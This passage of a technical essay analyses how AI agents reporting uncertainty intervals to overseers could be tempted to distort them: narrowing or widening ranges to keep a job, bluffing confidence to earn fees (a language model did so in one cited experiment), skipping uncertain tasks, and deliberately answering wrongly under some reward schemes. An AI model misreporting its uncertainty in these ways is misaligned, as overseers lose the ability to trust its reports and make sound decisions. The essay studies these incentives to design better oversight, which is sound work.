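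When the agent's belief is skewed, the interval score and hit-or-miss scoring can favour different ranges under the same cap on width. Suppose an agent waiting for an approval thinks the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days, so short delays are most likely. If the cap is 10 days, hit-or-miss scoring favours 0 to 10 days, which has a 63% chance of being right. The interval score gives more weight to long overruns, so the best range is 3.1 to 13.1 days, where the delay is equally likely to fall below or above the range, but the chance of being right is only 46%.

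### Contests that reward only the winner

In many forecasting contests, only the best scorer gets anything, so a forecaster tries to beat the others rather than maximize its expected score. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example with single probabilities. Two forecasters believe that an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports anything above 90%, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has an 80% chance.

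Forecasters do act on this incentive. The winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest on Kaggle, a data-science platform, told the organisers that the winning entry came from modelling the other competitors' submissions as well as the games. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) describes the same incentive in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus that pay only the top few places.

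A tiny distortion of an interval can be enough to win a contest. Suppose two agents share the belief of the running example, the lower interval score wins, and the first agent honestly states 83.6 to 116.4. The second states 83.8 to 116.5. Its range is slightly narrower, so it wins if the job ends inside it, and its upper end is slightly higher, so it also wins if the job runs over. It loses only if the job takes less than about 83.8 hours, so it wins about 95% of the time. However, it has to guess its rival's range to do this, and a rival that reasons the same way will not stay honest. Against many rivals, narrowing is probably the better gamble, because the winner is likely to be an agent whose very narrow range happened to contain the actual time.

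Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a deterministic rule for picking the winner makes honesty strictly best. They propose a lottery instead, in which a better proper score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. Forecasters then maximize their chance of winning by maximizing their expected score. The drawback is that the most accurate forecaster sometimes loses.

An agent that can choose its tasks can improve its average score without misreporting anything. Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster judged by its average Brier score should skip questions that are too uncertain, even if it knows their exact probabilities. The same holds for intervals. If an agent's belief is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, an honest 90% interval has an expected interval score of about 4.1σ, where lower is better. An agent with an average score of 41 can therefore improve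 it by declining every job with a σ above 10 hours, but those are the jobs for which the overseer most needs a range.

### Payment when the event happens

When the quantity is a date or a running time, the overseer often scores the forecast as soon as the event occurs. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, show that even a proper score then fails to make honesty the forecaster's best strategy if the forecaster values early rewards more than late ones. The forecaster gains by overstating the chance of an early event, because a forecast that proves right next week is rewarded next week, while a reward in ten years hardly matters to the forecaster now.

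They prove this for forecasts that consist of a full probability distribution, but the same reasoning applies to the interval score. Suppose a point received after t hours is worth e^(−rt) points now. Minimizing the discounted score is the same as minimizing the ordinary score under a different belief, whose density is proportional to

e^(−rt) × f(t)

If f is normal, the new belief is also normal, with the same standard deviation σ and a mean that is earlier by rσ². With a discount rate of 1% an hour, the agent in the running example moves its range one hour earlier, so that it runs from 82.6 to 115.4. If σ were 30, the agent would move the range nine hours earlier. The distortion shifts the range without changing its width, and the shift grows with the agent's uncertainty.

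Other beliefs can also give a narrower interval. Hoga and Lehmann consider the case where every moment up to a deadline is equally likely. If the deadline is 100 days away and a reward on the last day is worth 37% of an immediate one, the 90% interval with the highest expected reward runs from day 3 to day 92, while the honest one runs from day 5 to day 95. An extremely impatient forecaster would put both ends of the interval at the earliest possible moment.

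Their evidence comes from people forecasting single probabilities. On Metaculus, they compared 775 questions that had a fixed resolution date with 798 about events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among 202 active forecasters, the average forecast was about 79% for deadline events that happened 70% of the time, but close to 70% for fixed-date events that happened equally often. The gap remained when they compared each forecaster's own answers and balanced the topics. A tendency to expect things too soon could produce the same gap. However, forecasts were too low, as the incentive predicts, in a limited set of questions that asked whether an event would *not* happen, which counts against that explanation. Whether an AI agent discounts in this way will depend on how its training rewarded it.

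Hoga and Lehmann consider increasing later rewards to cancel the discount, but the overseer would need to know the forecaster's discount rate. They prefer to score all forecasts on a date fixed in advance. For the database job, the overseer could score the range after 200 hours even if the job finishes after 90. The agent then waits the same time for its score whenever the job finishes, so it has no reason to favour early outcomes.

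## What changes when the overseer acts on the report?

A fixed scoring date removes one reason to distort a range, but the agent may also care what the overseer does with the range. Suppose the overseer of the database job can intervene by giving the job to a contractor, and the agent wants to keep it.

A lenient overseer intervenes only if the agent's whole range for the job's length is above 80 hours. The agent's honest range is 83.6 to 116.4 hours, so it would lose the job by reporting it. If it keeps the range centred on 100, it needs a half-width of at least 20 hours, so it widens the range. A strict overseer intervenes unless the whole range is below 110 hours. The agent would again lose the job by reporting its honest range, but this time it needs a half-width below 10 hours, so it narrows the range.

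The agent has the same belief and preference in both cases, but the burden of proof determines whether it overstates or understates its uncertainty. A wide range protects the agent from the lenient overseer, who needs evidence to intervene, but hurts it with the strict overseer, who needs evidence to leave it alone. An agent that would rather lose the job has the opposite incentives, so it narrows its range for the lenient overseer and widens it for the strict one.

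### How large a stake in the score would deter this?

The agent needs to move only the end of its interval that the rule depends on. Under the interval score, it loses about 6 points if it narrows the interval by lowering the upper end to 110, but only about 1.1 if it widens the interval by lowering the lower end to 80. If keeping the job is worth $100 to the agent, the penalty per point has to be more than $93 to deter widening, but only more than about $17 to deter narrowing.

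A price of $93 a point is steep. An honest agent expects a score of about 41, so it would lose roughly $3,850 per job to offset a $100 temptation. The overseer could repay this expected loss as a flat fee without changing the incentives, but the agent would still lose more than $18,000 on a job that ran 10 hours past the range.

No penalty deters every agent, because the penalty grows with the square of the distortion and is therefore tiny for small ones. If the honest lower end is 80.5, moving it to 80 loses the agent only about 0.03 points. With a larger penalty, fewer agents distort their reports, but some whose honest values are just beyond the decision threshold always will. A wrong decision usually does the overseer the least harm in these cases.

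### Cheap talk

Many overseers don't score ranges. Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be verified. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a sender who knows a quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's message. They proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the quantity lies in.

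Suppose jobs take between 50 and 150 hours, with all lengths equally likely, and the agent knows each job's exact length. The overseer reserves machines for as long as it expects the job to take. The agent wants 10 hours more than the job needs, and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the hours reserved and the hours it wants. If the overseer believed exact figures, the agent would add 10 hours to each. The overseer would learn to subtract 10, the agent would add more, and soon the overseer could no longer infer a job's length from the figure reported.

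Two coarse messages, "50 to 80" and "80 to 150", can still work. The overseer reserves 65 hours for the first and 115 for the second. If the job takes 80 hours, the agent wants 90, and both reservations are 25 hours off, so it has no preference between the messages. It prefers the first message for shorter jobs and the second for longer ones. The agent can no longer exaggerate slightly, because switching to the higher message adds 50 hours to the reservation.

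The messages get less precise as the two sides' interests diverge. An agent that wants only 2 extra hours can use five ranges, with widths of 4, 12, 20, 28 and 36 hours. If it wants 25 or more extra hours, the overseer can learn nothing from its messages. The agent always knows the exact length, so the width of "80 to 150" comes from the conflict of interest, not from the agent's uncertainty.

Cheap talk fails completely when the decision is yes or no and the agent always wants the same answer, as in the database job. If some message let the agent keep the job, every agent would send it, and the overseer would learn nothing.

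Even a small penalty for misreporting can change this. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models a sender who is penalized for departing from a private reference point, such as an internal estimate. With no penalty the model reduces to cheap talk, but with a small one there are equilibria in which the receiver learns almost everything. The sender exaggerates so much, and by amounts that depend so strongly on the truth, that noise in the reference point hardly matters. But the receiver has to know how to decode the exaggeration, and the sender can end up worse off than if it had communicated nothing.

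### Reputation

An agent that gives many ranges may also have a reputation to protect. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) model reputational damage as a penalty that grows with the gap between a sender's claims and the true frequencies. One of their examples is the property site Redfin, which used "hot" to mean that a home had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. They tracked 2,150 hot homes in Cook County, Illinois, and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

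In one model, a seller wants a customer to buy every product, whatever its quality. A quarter of the products are good, and the customer buys only if a product has at least a 50% chance of being good. If there is no penalty for false claims, the seller recommends everything and the customer buys nothing. If the penalty is large enough, the seller's best strategy is to say that half the products each have a 50% chance of being good and the other half have no chance. Both claims are true, and the customer buys every product in the first half.

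The seller knows exactly which products are good, but it pairs each good one with a bad one. This is garbling, which means adding noise to one's information before reporting it. An agent that gave the same wide, calibrated range for every job would also escape a penalty for miscalibration.

When the seller loses less by making false claims, the customer buys only some of the recommended products, which reduces the seller's gain from recommending more bad ones. If products have more than two levels of quality, a seller who loses little by making false claims also makes more extreme claims. An extreme claim is further from the truth when overused, so the customer can more easily believe that the seller isn't overusing it.

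### The Confidence Game

Guo and Shmaya assume a penalty for a bad record. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) derives that penalty from how a user reacts to a failure. The user has two tasks, one after the other. She can do each task herself, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI agent to try it. The fee is a smaller burden to her than the effort, and the agent earns it whether or not it succeeds.

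The agent is either honest or strategic, and either more or less able. The user knows only how likely each type is. Each task is easy or hard for the agent, and a more able agent finds more tasks easy. The agent knows its exact chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one gives whichever report earns it the most in fees over two rounds, which it may weight differently.

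The user then decides whether to delegate. If she delegates, she sees whether the agent succeeded and updates her beliefs about its honesty and ability. If she does the task herself, she never finds out how the agent would have done. An agent that gives a low report on a hard task therefore loses the fee but also avoids a visible failure.

Suppose agents succeed at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and the user gains from delegating only when the chance of success is above 60%. Half the agents find 70% of tasks easy, and the other half find 30% easy. In the last round, a strategic agent has no future fees to protect, so it always reports high confidence if the user delegates only on high reports. If the user believes that at least a quarter of agents are honest, high reports are still reliable enough for her to delegate. Otherwise, she does every task herself.

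**Why strategic agents misreport.** Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting by strategic agents is not an equilibrium in either round, even though agents have a reputation to protect in the first. Suppose the user expects honest reports in the first round. She then takes every high report to mean an easy task, and since easy tasks sometimes fail, she blames any failure on bad luck. An agent with a hard task can therefore report high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if the task fails.

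**When agents always inflate.** Consider a user who delegates only after a high report. A bluff on a hard task earns the current fee for certain. If a failure would end the user's trust, the bluff also loses the next fee with a probability of 80%. Let δ be the weight the agent puts on the current fee and 1 − δ the weight it puts on the next one. Bluffing then pays if

δ > 0.8 × (1 − δ)

which means that δ must be above about 44%. The table shows when always reporting high confidence is the strategic agent's only equilibrium strategy in the first round.

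| The user's trust if all strategic agents always report high | Full inflation is the only equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Survives even a failure | At any δ |
| Survives a success but not a failure | If δ is above 44% |
| Ends after either outcome | If δ is above 50% |

In the example, the user keeps trusting an agent after a failure if she believes that more than about 83% of agents are honest. If she believes that between 25% and 83% are honest, she keeps trusting it only after a success, and a patient agent bluffs on some of its hard tasks. When her belief is in the part of that range above about 42%, the agent bluffs just often enough that one failure leaves her undecided about trusting it again. It bluffs on 21% of hard tasks if she believes that half of agents are honest, and on 49% if she believes that 70% are. More trust leads to more bluffing in this part of the range because the user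 excuses failures more readily.

If she believes that fewer than about 42% of agents are honest, bluffing at the earlier rate would leave too many strategic agents among those that report low confidence, and she would trust none of them with the second task. The strategic agent therefore bluffs more often, which makes a low report a better sign of honesty, but only enough to leave her undecided about trusting an agent that gives one. If she believes that a third of agents are honest, the strategic agent bluffs on 41% of its hard tasks.

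**When agents under-report.** A strategic agent has no reason to report low confidence on an easy task unless the user is at least as willing to delegate after a low report. For that, she must see low reports as the better sign of an easy task, or at least as an equally good one. Let h be the share of agents she believes to be honest, and let a and b be the shares of easy and hard tasks on which strategic agents report high confidence. She then gets a high report on a share h + (1 − h)a of easy tasks and (1 − h)b of hard ones. For a low report to be the better sign, high reports must be at least as common on hard tasks, so

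b − a ≥ h/(1 − h)

The left side can't be more than 1, so h can't be more than one half. Arghal and colleagues prove that the user must believe fewer than half of agents are honest. In these equilibria, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some hard ones.

The proofs cover two rounds and a user who never delegates just to learn about the agent. They also exclude equilibria whose last round could be replaced by one that both sides prefer. A language model placed in the agent's role also bluffed, though less than the theory predicts.

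The agent's fee also affects its incentive to be cautious. Arghal and colleagues contrast their game with a model by Camara and Dupuis in which an expert's only reward is its reputation. That expert advises against action too often, because inaction reveals less about its judgement. An agent that earns fees loses work if it is equally cautious.

Feedback can also change how much users rely on an agent. In a pilot study with 180 people, Doula, Herzog and colleagues (*Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, 2026) told participants after every item whether the AI had been right, and scored the participants' own decisions. Participants verified more answers and blindly accepted about half as many wrong ones. The AI signalled uncertainty in a fixed way, so the study doesn't show how a strategic agent would respond.

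### From high and low reports to intervals

A report in the Confidence Game has only two possible values, but a threshold rule also reduces an interval to two. For the strict overseer, an interval whose upper end is below 110 hours works like a high report. The argument against honesty also applies to intervals, because even honest 90% intervals miss one time in ten. An overseer who expects honesty will forgive a miss, so the agent can narrow its intervals and pass off the extra misses as bad luck.

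How far a job falls outside the reported range gives the overseer evidence beyond the fact that it fell outside. If 90 to 110 hours were an honest 90% range from a normally distributed belief, the standard deviation would be about 6 hours, and only about one job in 50,000 would run past 125 hours. Under the agent's actual belief, about one in 160 would. An overrun that large would be hard to excuse, but most narrowed ranges never produce one.

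With the lenient overseer, an agent can improve its reputation by widening its range. A range of 80 to 120 hours lets the agent keep the job and misses only 5% of the time. The Confidence Game has no equivalent report, because the one that usually wins a task there also exposes the agent to a visible failure. Its theorems therefore have little bearing on widening. An overseer who judges agents only by their misses will encourage them to widen their ranges.

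### Deducting the agent's gain

One response is to cancel what the agent gains from the decision. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster about the chance of rain before booking either a park or a banquet hall for a ceremony. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor books the hall. Under an ordinary proper scoring rule, the forecaster would still have a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

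Boutilier proves that honesty is the forecaster's best strategy only if the payment equals a proper score minus the forecaster's gain from the decision. His proof covers probability forecasts over a finite list of outcomes, but the same subtraction works with the interval score. If keeping the database job is worth V points to the agent, the overseer adds V points to the agent's penalty whenever it lets the agent keep the job. The added penalty cancels the gain, so the honest range is again the agent's best report.

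An expert who is free to decline may say nothing and hope for a decision they like. To prevent this, the decision maker has to pay enough that an honest expert always does at least as well as they would under their favourite decision. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests match the decision maker's, who have little stake in the decision, or who can't refuse. Overseers can usually require an AI agent to answer, so participation is probably the smaller problem here.

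The larger problem is that the overseer has to know V. Boutilier shows that if the overseer knows each of the expert's gains to within a range of δ points, the expert can gain at most 2δ by misreporting. But in the running example, if the overseer sets V only 1.1 points too low, the deduction no longer deters the agent from moving its lower end to 80. If the overseer sets V too high, an agent that should keep the job may distort its range to lose it. For a trained model, perhaps nobody knows V, and a deduction affects its behaviour only if training has made it seek points.

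The overseer could also keep its decision rule secret. Suppose keeping the job is worth 5 points and the agent thinks the lenient overseer's line could be anywhere between 70 and 90 hours. The agent does best by reporting a lower end of about 82.2 hours, compared with 80 if it knew the line was at 80 and 83.6 if it were honest. As Boutilier notes, secrecy reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. An agent that sees many decisions may work out where the line is.

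### Moving the line

*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) keeps the agent's stake in approval but changes the approval threshold. In its main example, an agent reports its probability of success, and the overseer does best to approve it if the true probability is above 40%. The agent loses points under the Brier score for misreporting but gains the equivalent of 0.09 points if approved. If its true probability is 40%, reporting r loses it (r − 0.4)² points, so it is willing to report up to 70%, where the loss equals the 0.09 gain.

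The overseer should therefore approve only reports of 70% or more. Agents with a chance between 40% and 70% all report exactly 70% and get approval. Agents below 40% would lose more by claiming 70% than approval is worth, so they report honestly and the overseer turns them down. Every decision is right even though many reports are false. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that any approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly gives some of them a reason to misreport.

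The overseer again must know how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. If approval were worth more than 0.36 points in the example, an agent with a 40% chance would be willing to claim certainty, and no cutoff would separate the agents. A report of 70% would also mislead anyone else who took it at face value.

Lovén and Tarkoma claim these results only for agents whose private information is a single number. A range depends on at least two numbers, the agent's central estimate and its uncertainty. Suppose the lenient overseer wants to intervene whenever the honest lower end is above 80 hours, and keeping the job is worth 1.07 points to the agent. If the agent's standard deviation is 10 hours, the overseer should set the line at 76.4 hours. If it is 20 hours, the line should be at 75.1. The overseer can't choose between these two lines without knowing the agent's uncertainty,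 which it wanted to learn from the range.

### Asking someone else

The overseer can instead get the range from a separate forecaster that earns a score for accuracy and gains nothing from the decision. A proper scoring rule then makes honesty the forecaster's best strategy. The forecaster also has no control over the job, so it can't delay the work to make the result fall within its range.

But the forecaster usually knows less than the agent, which has seen the data and the code. If the forecaster asks the agent how the work is going, the agent has the same reason as before to distort its answer. A second copy of the agent's model may not be independent, because training could have made both copies prefer the same decision. Using several forecasters makes it easier to notice an unusual range, but Lovén and Tarkoma warn that it can also lead to ratings shopping, in which an interested party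 picks the forecaster whose answer suits it. The overseer itself therefore has to choose the forecaster, and must not base the choice on whether earlier forecasts let the agent keep its work.

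## Why are the intervals of present models too narrow?

Even a separate forecaster with no stake in the decision has to judge how wide its range should be, and current models do this badly. When researchers ask them for 90%, 95% or 99% intervals, the true value falls outside far more often than it should, including in tests where the model has nothing to gain from a narrow range.

### Forecasts of news events

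In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models 1,000 forecasting questions. An automated pipeline wrote the questions from news reports, and the answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after every model's training data ended. One question asks for the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, in millions of ounces. In the main setting, a model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a lower bound, a median and an upper bound.

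No model's 90% intervals covered 90% of the answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest coverage, 61.5%. If the forecast errors were normally distributed around the middle of each interval, Gemini's intervals would need to be about 1.3 times as wide to reach 90%, and DeepSeek's about 1.9 times. Coverage can also be low because intervals are in the wrong place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68% and had a relatively poor interval score, which Qin and Andriushchenko attribute to intervals that were wide and still missed the answer.

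Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained the true answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000, and several models fell below half. Coverage also fell with the number of searches, from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The extra searching probably didn't cause this drop, since models search longer when a question is hard.

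More reasoning helped some models. Qin and Andriushchenko varied the reasoning effort in a simpler setting, where the models received background information but could not search. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort. GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78% at medium effort and fell to 76% at high effort.

The width of the models' ranges does partly reflect how likely they are to be wrong. Every model tended to give wider ranges, relative to the true value, on questions where the midpoint was further off. Part of that trend may be an artefact, because the benchmark divides both the width and the error by the true value. A range of 80 to 120 has a relative width of 0.4 and no error if the answer is 100, but a relative width of 0.8 and a relative error of 1 if the answer is 50.

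The wording of the request also matters. When the prompt asked for a range without naming a probability, instead of asking for 90%, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%, and its average interval score, where lower is better, rose from 7.3 to 11.4. So the model does respond to the stated probability, but its coverage still falls short of 90%.

### Intervals that agents compute from data

Newer models have the same problem when they calculate their intervals. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They gave the models stories about a cause and an effect, such as irrigation and soil erosion, each with a table of often noisy data. The models wrote code to estimate the size of the effect and a 95% interval for it. The researchers knew the true effect because a program had generated the data.

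Of 2,231 intervals, 39% contained the true value. The share was 79% when the data were clean and 29% when the noise was worst. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was reasonably accurate but the interval was too narrow. The typical interval in this group would have needed to be 2.7 times as wide to reach the true value. In almost all the other misses, the estimate was well off. Of GPT-6 Astra's intervals, 46% contained the true value.

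The agents' code suggests a non-strategic explanation for the narrow intervals. In 95% of the failed analyses that Leban and colleagues examined, the agent had used a textbook formula or the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on random resamples of the data. Successful analyses used the same methods about as often. These methods measure how much an estimate would vary from sample to sample, but they usually leave out the chance that the analyst has chosen the wrong model.

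In one task the true effect was 0.42, and different ways of adjusting for a hidden variable gave answers between 0.11 and 0.82. Claude Opus 4.8 tried the task three times and estimated 0.41, 0.20 and 0.82. An interval computed within one run leaves out this spread between runs. Human analysts make the same mistake. An agent that calculates an interval with a standard formula and copies it into its answer may be reporting all the uncertainty it knows about.

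### Too little response to difficulty

Ranges would also be too narrow on hard questions if models adjusted their confidence too little for difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of this in eleven models from 2025 or earlier, mostly using single confidence figures rather than ranges. Across all question sets, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time, but they were underconfident on the easy sets.

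One of the tests, *LifeEval*, is close to an interval task. Given a person's sex and current age, the model estimates their age at death and the probability that this estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers set the margin and can compare the model's probability with official US life tables. On average, the models gave a probability of 34% for a one-year margin, when the real chance was 10%, and 81% for a 20-year margin, when the real chance was 92%.

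Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, which psychologists have also proposed for people. If confidence is only a noisy guide to accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. This can happen without any motive to look confident. The five reasoning models in the study, which work through a problem before answering, were much better calibrated. On *LifeEval*, their average confidence was 53.5% and their accuracy was 54.2%, while the six ordinary chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy.

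The same weak response would explain why coverage in *QuantSightBench* drops on large quantities and long searches. But it can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make ranges too wide on easy questions, and coverage was only 86% even on questions that took a single search.

Models may also have little information to go on. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) asked six models for probability distributions over real-world quantities and found the distributions about as useful as five observations drawn from the data. A well-calibrated range based on so little information would often be wide. A model that knows more is also not necessarily better at judging its own uncertainty. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the single confidence figures of 15 models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

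### Flat coverage and the "perception tunnel"

In *FermiEval*, Epstein and colleagues tested small, inexpensive models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on questions from a school science competition. Each question asks for the order of magnitude of a quantity, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 to the power 13). They asked the models for intervals at the 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% levels, and coverage hardly changed as the level rose.

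One proposed explanation for the narrow intervals is a "perception tunnel". The hypothesis is that the model's information supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but on each query the model uses only a slice of that distribution and treats it as the whole. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, β, but starts at a random point.

Take the running example, in which the agent's full belief has a mean of 100 hours and a standard deviation of 10, and let β be 0.65. On one query the agent might work with the part between the 10th and 75th percentiles, and state a 90% interval of about 89 to 106 hours. On another it might work with the 30th to 95th percentiles and state about 96 to 114. Each range holds 90% of its slice, which is only 58.5% of the full belief. If the full belief is calibrated, then

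coverage = β × nominal level

so raising the level from 90% to 99.8% lifts coverage only from 58.5% to 64.9%.

The table compares GPT-4o-mini's coverage with the coverage predicted by three possible explanations, each adjusted to give 64% at the 99% level. The explanation in the last column is that the model's beliefs follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation is too small.

| Nominal level | Observed | Perception tunnel | Same width at every level | Standard deviation too small |
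|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 58% | 64% | 44% |
| 95% | 59% | 61% | 64% | 51% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 64% | 64% |

An overly narrow belief alone doesn't fit the results well, because an agent with one would still widen its range a good deal between 90% and 99% confidence. The tunnel and fixed-width explanations both fit roughly. With 500 test questions, each observed coverage figure is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so we can't tell the two apart from coverage alone. The fixed width would be the same habit that Jørgensen and colleagues saw in students, who gave much the same range whatever confidence level they were asked for.

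Repeated questioning might show whether the tunnel hypothesis is right or the model simply gives a fixed width around a steady best guess. Under the tunnel hypothesis, the ranges should shift from query to query, and an overseer could recover the full belief by asking many times and taking the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Each lower end lies at the percentile I + 0.05β of the full belief, where the starting point I is uniform between 0 and 1 − β, so the 5th percentile of the lower ends lies at 0.05(1 − β) + 0.05β = 0.05. With a fixed width, the model would produce nearly the same range each time, and asking again would help the overseer little.

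Epstein and colleagues present the tunnel as an assumption that fits the data, and they did not look for it inside a model. Larger models also seem less extreme. The three that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence widened their ranges as the level rose, though by too little.

### Do token probabilities reveal a wider belief?

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and Epstein and colleagues used these probabilities to build intervals without asking the model to state them. They told GPT-4o-mini to answer with a whole number only, recorded the probabilities of its 20 most likely first tokens, and added numbers in order of probability until the total passed the nominal level. The range spanning those numbers covered 85% of answers at the 90% level, 89% at 95% and 90% at 99%. The model's stated intervals had covered between 59% and 64%.

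The token-based ranges had higher coverage than the stated ones, but they were also wider, and the extra coverage did not always make up for the extra width. At the 90% level, their interval score was worse than that of the stated ranges, 33.3 against 27.9 (lower is better). At the 99% level, it was better, 191 against 238. The higher coverage therefore does not by itself show that the model has more information about its uncertainty than its stated ranges reflect.

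Michael and colleagues made a similar comparison for GPT-4o and two Llama models, using confidence in single answers, but found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probabilities, and often slightly better. They note that their comparison is flawed because the models reasoned in writing first. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain, whatever doubts came before. *FermiEval* avoided this problem by allowing only a number. Its result may therefore better reflect a model's probabilities before it commits to an answer, but it comes from one small, old model.

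### What evaluators reward

Training could also have favoured narrow ranges, because people often prefer them. In a 1995 study, Yaniv and Foster gave participants two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations, 140 to 150 and 50 to 300. Only the wide range contained the true number, which was 159 at the time, but 90% of participants preferred the narrow one.

The participants' preference for the narrow range was reasonable if both estimates were 90% intervals, because the interval score, where lower is better, also favours it. The narrow range has a width of 10 and misses by 9, so it scores 10 + 20 × 9 = 190, while the wide range scores 250. The participants were wrong only if the ranges were given at a higher confidence level. At 95%, the penalty for a miss doubles, and the narrow range scores 370 against the wide range's 250.

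Wide ranges do better when people judge afterwards whether a forecast was correct. In *The boundary effect* (2018), Teigen, Løhre and Hohle found that people treated any outcome inside a wide range as correctly predicted, but judged a narrow range wrong if the same outcome fell outside it. Whether training rewards wide or narrow ranges may therefore depend on what raters are asked. Asking them which answer is better, as developers usually do, seems to favour narrow ranges.

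Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a person. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how five reward models treat doubt. They worded right and wrong answers to knowledge and reasoning questions both directly and after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model should score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong answer, since the hedge warns the reader, but all five scored the direct one higher. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the reward models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average.

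Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' bias against hedging by removing the single direction in their internal activations that separates hedged from direct wording. Afterwards, the models scored direct answers higher on questions where they ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers higher where they ranked them wrongly. This suggests that the models had some information about which answers were doubtful, but a general penalty on hedging had outweighed it.

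Models rarely hedge. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked both in full and with a key detail missing. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. When the detail was missing and a model answered anyway, it was wrong 52% of the time instead of 39%, but it hedged its wrong answers barely more often. The instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Both studies concern wording rather than numerical intervals, and nobody has shown that a reward model scores "90 to 110 hours" above "84 to 116 hours".

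### Right-or-wrong grading

Automatic grading also encourages models to guess. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so a model scores best by always guessing.

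Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, and a model that is 60% sure does better to abstain.

This argument explains confident guesses better than narrow ranges. If a benchmark graded ranges as right or wrong, the best strategy would be to make them enormous. Ranges are more likely too narrow because most graded questions ask for a single answer, so training on them gives a model practice in finding the most probable value but no feedback on how far off it might be.

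*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* reports an experiment with small models that fits this account. Every model had to state its confidence along with its answer. Among the reward schemes that gave no incentive to answer wrongly, the one that rewarded only correct answers generally left the models most overconfident. Stated confidence did not affect the reward under that scheme, so overstating it brought no benefit.

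### Rewards that make models too vague

Developers can push a model too far the other way. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trained a model to write detailed image captions. When another model gave each caption a single overall score, the trained model learned to make fewer false statements largely by writing shorter captions that left out more of what was in the picture.

The paper proposes scoring individual claims instead, but a captioner could still avoid errors with phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B". The judge therefore counts a hedge as an error when the image is clear. A further penalty multiplies the reward by

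exp(−c × max(0, n − n₀))

where n is the number of vague phrases, n₀ is an allowance that depends on the caption's length, and c sets the severity. This extra penalty counts phrases without asking whether the doubt was justified. On a blurred photograph, an honest captioner might exceed the allowance and lose points for it. A penalty on width alone would treat an agent with a truly uncertain job in the same way.

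Rewarding confidence only when it is accurate avoids this problem, but can create another. As an earlier section described, models trained on the Brier score alone learned to answer wrongly on purpose with almost no confidence. The 2026 analysis of reward functions works out which rewards are safe from this. Let a model earn f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one when it states confidence c. If its real chance of being right is p, it expects

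E = p f(c) + (1 − p) g(c)

For a model to do best by reporting its confidence honestly, its expected reward E must be highest at c = p, which requires p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0. An honest model's expected reward then changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). So as long as a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one given with the same confidence, the model never gains by making itself more likely to be wrong.

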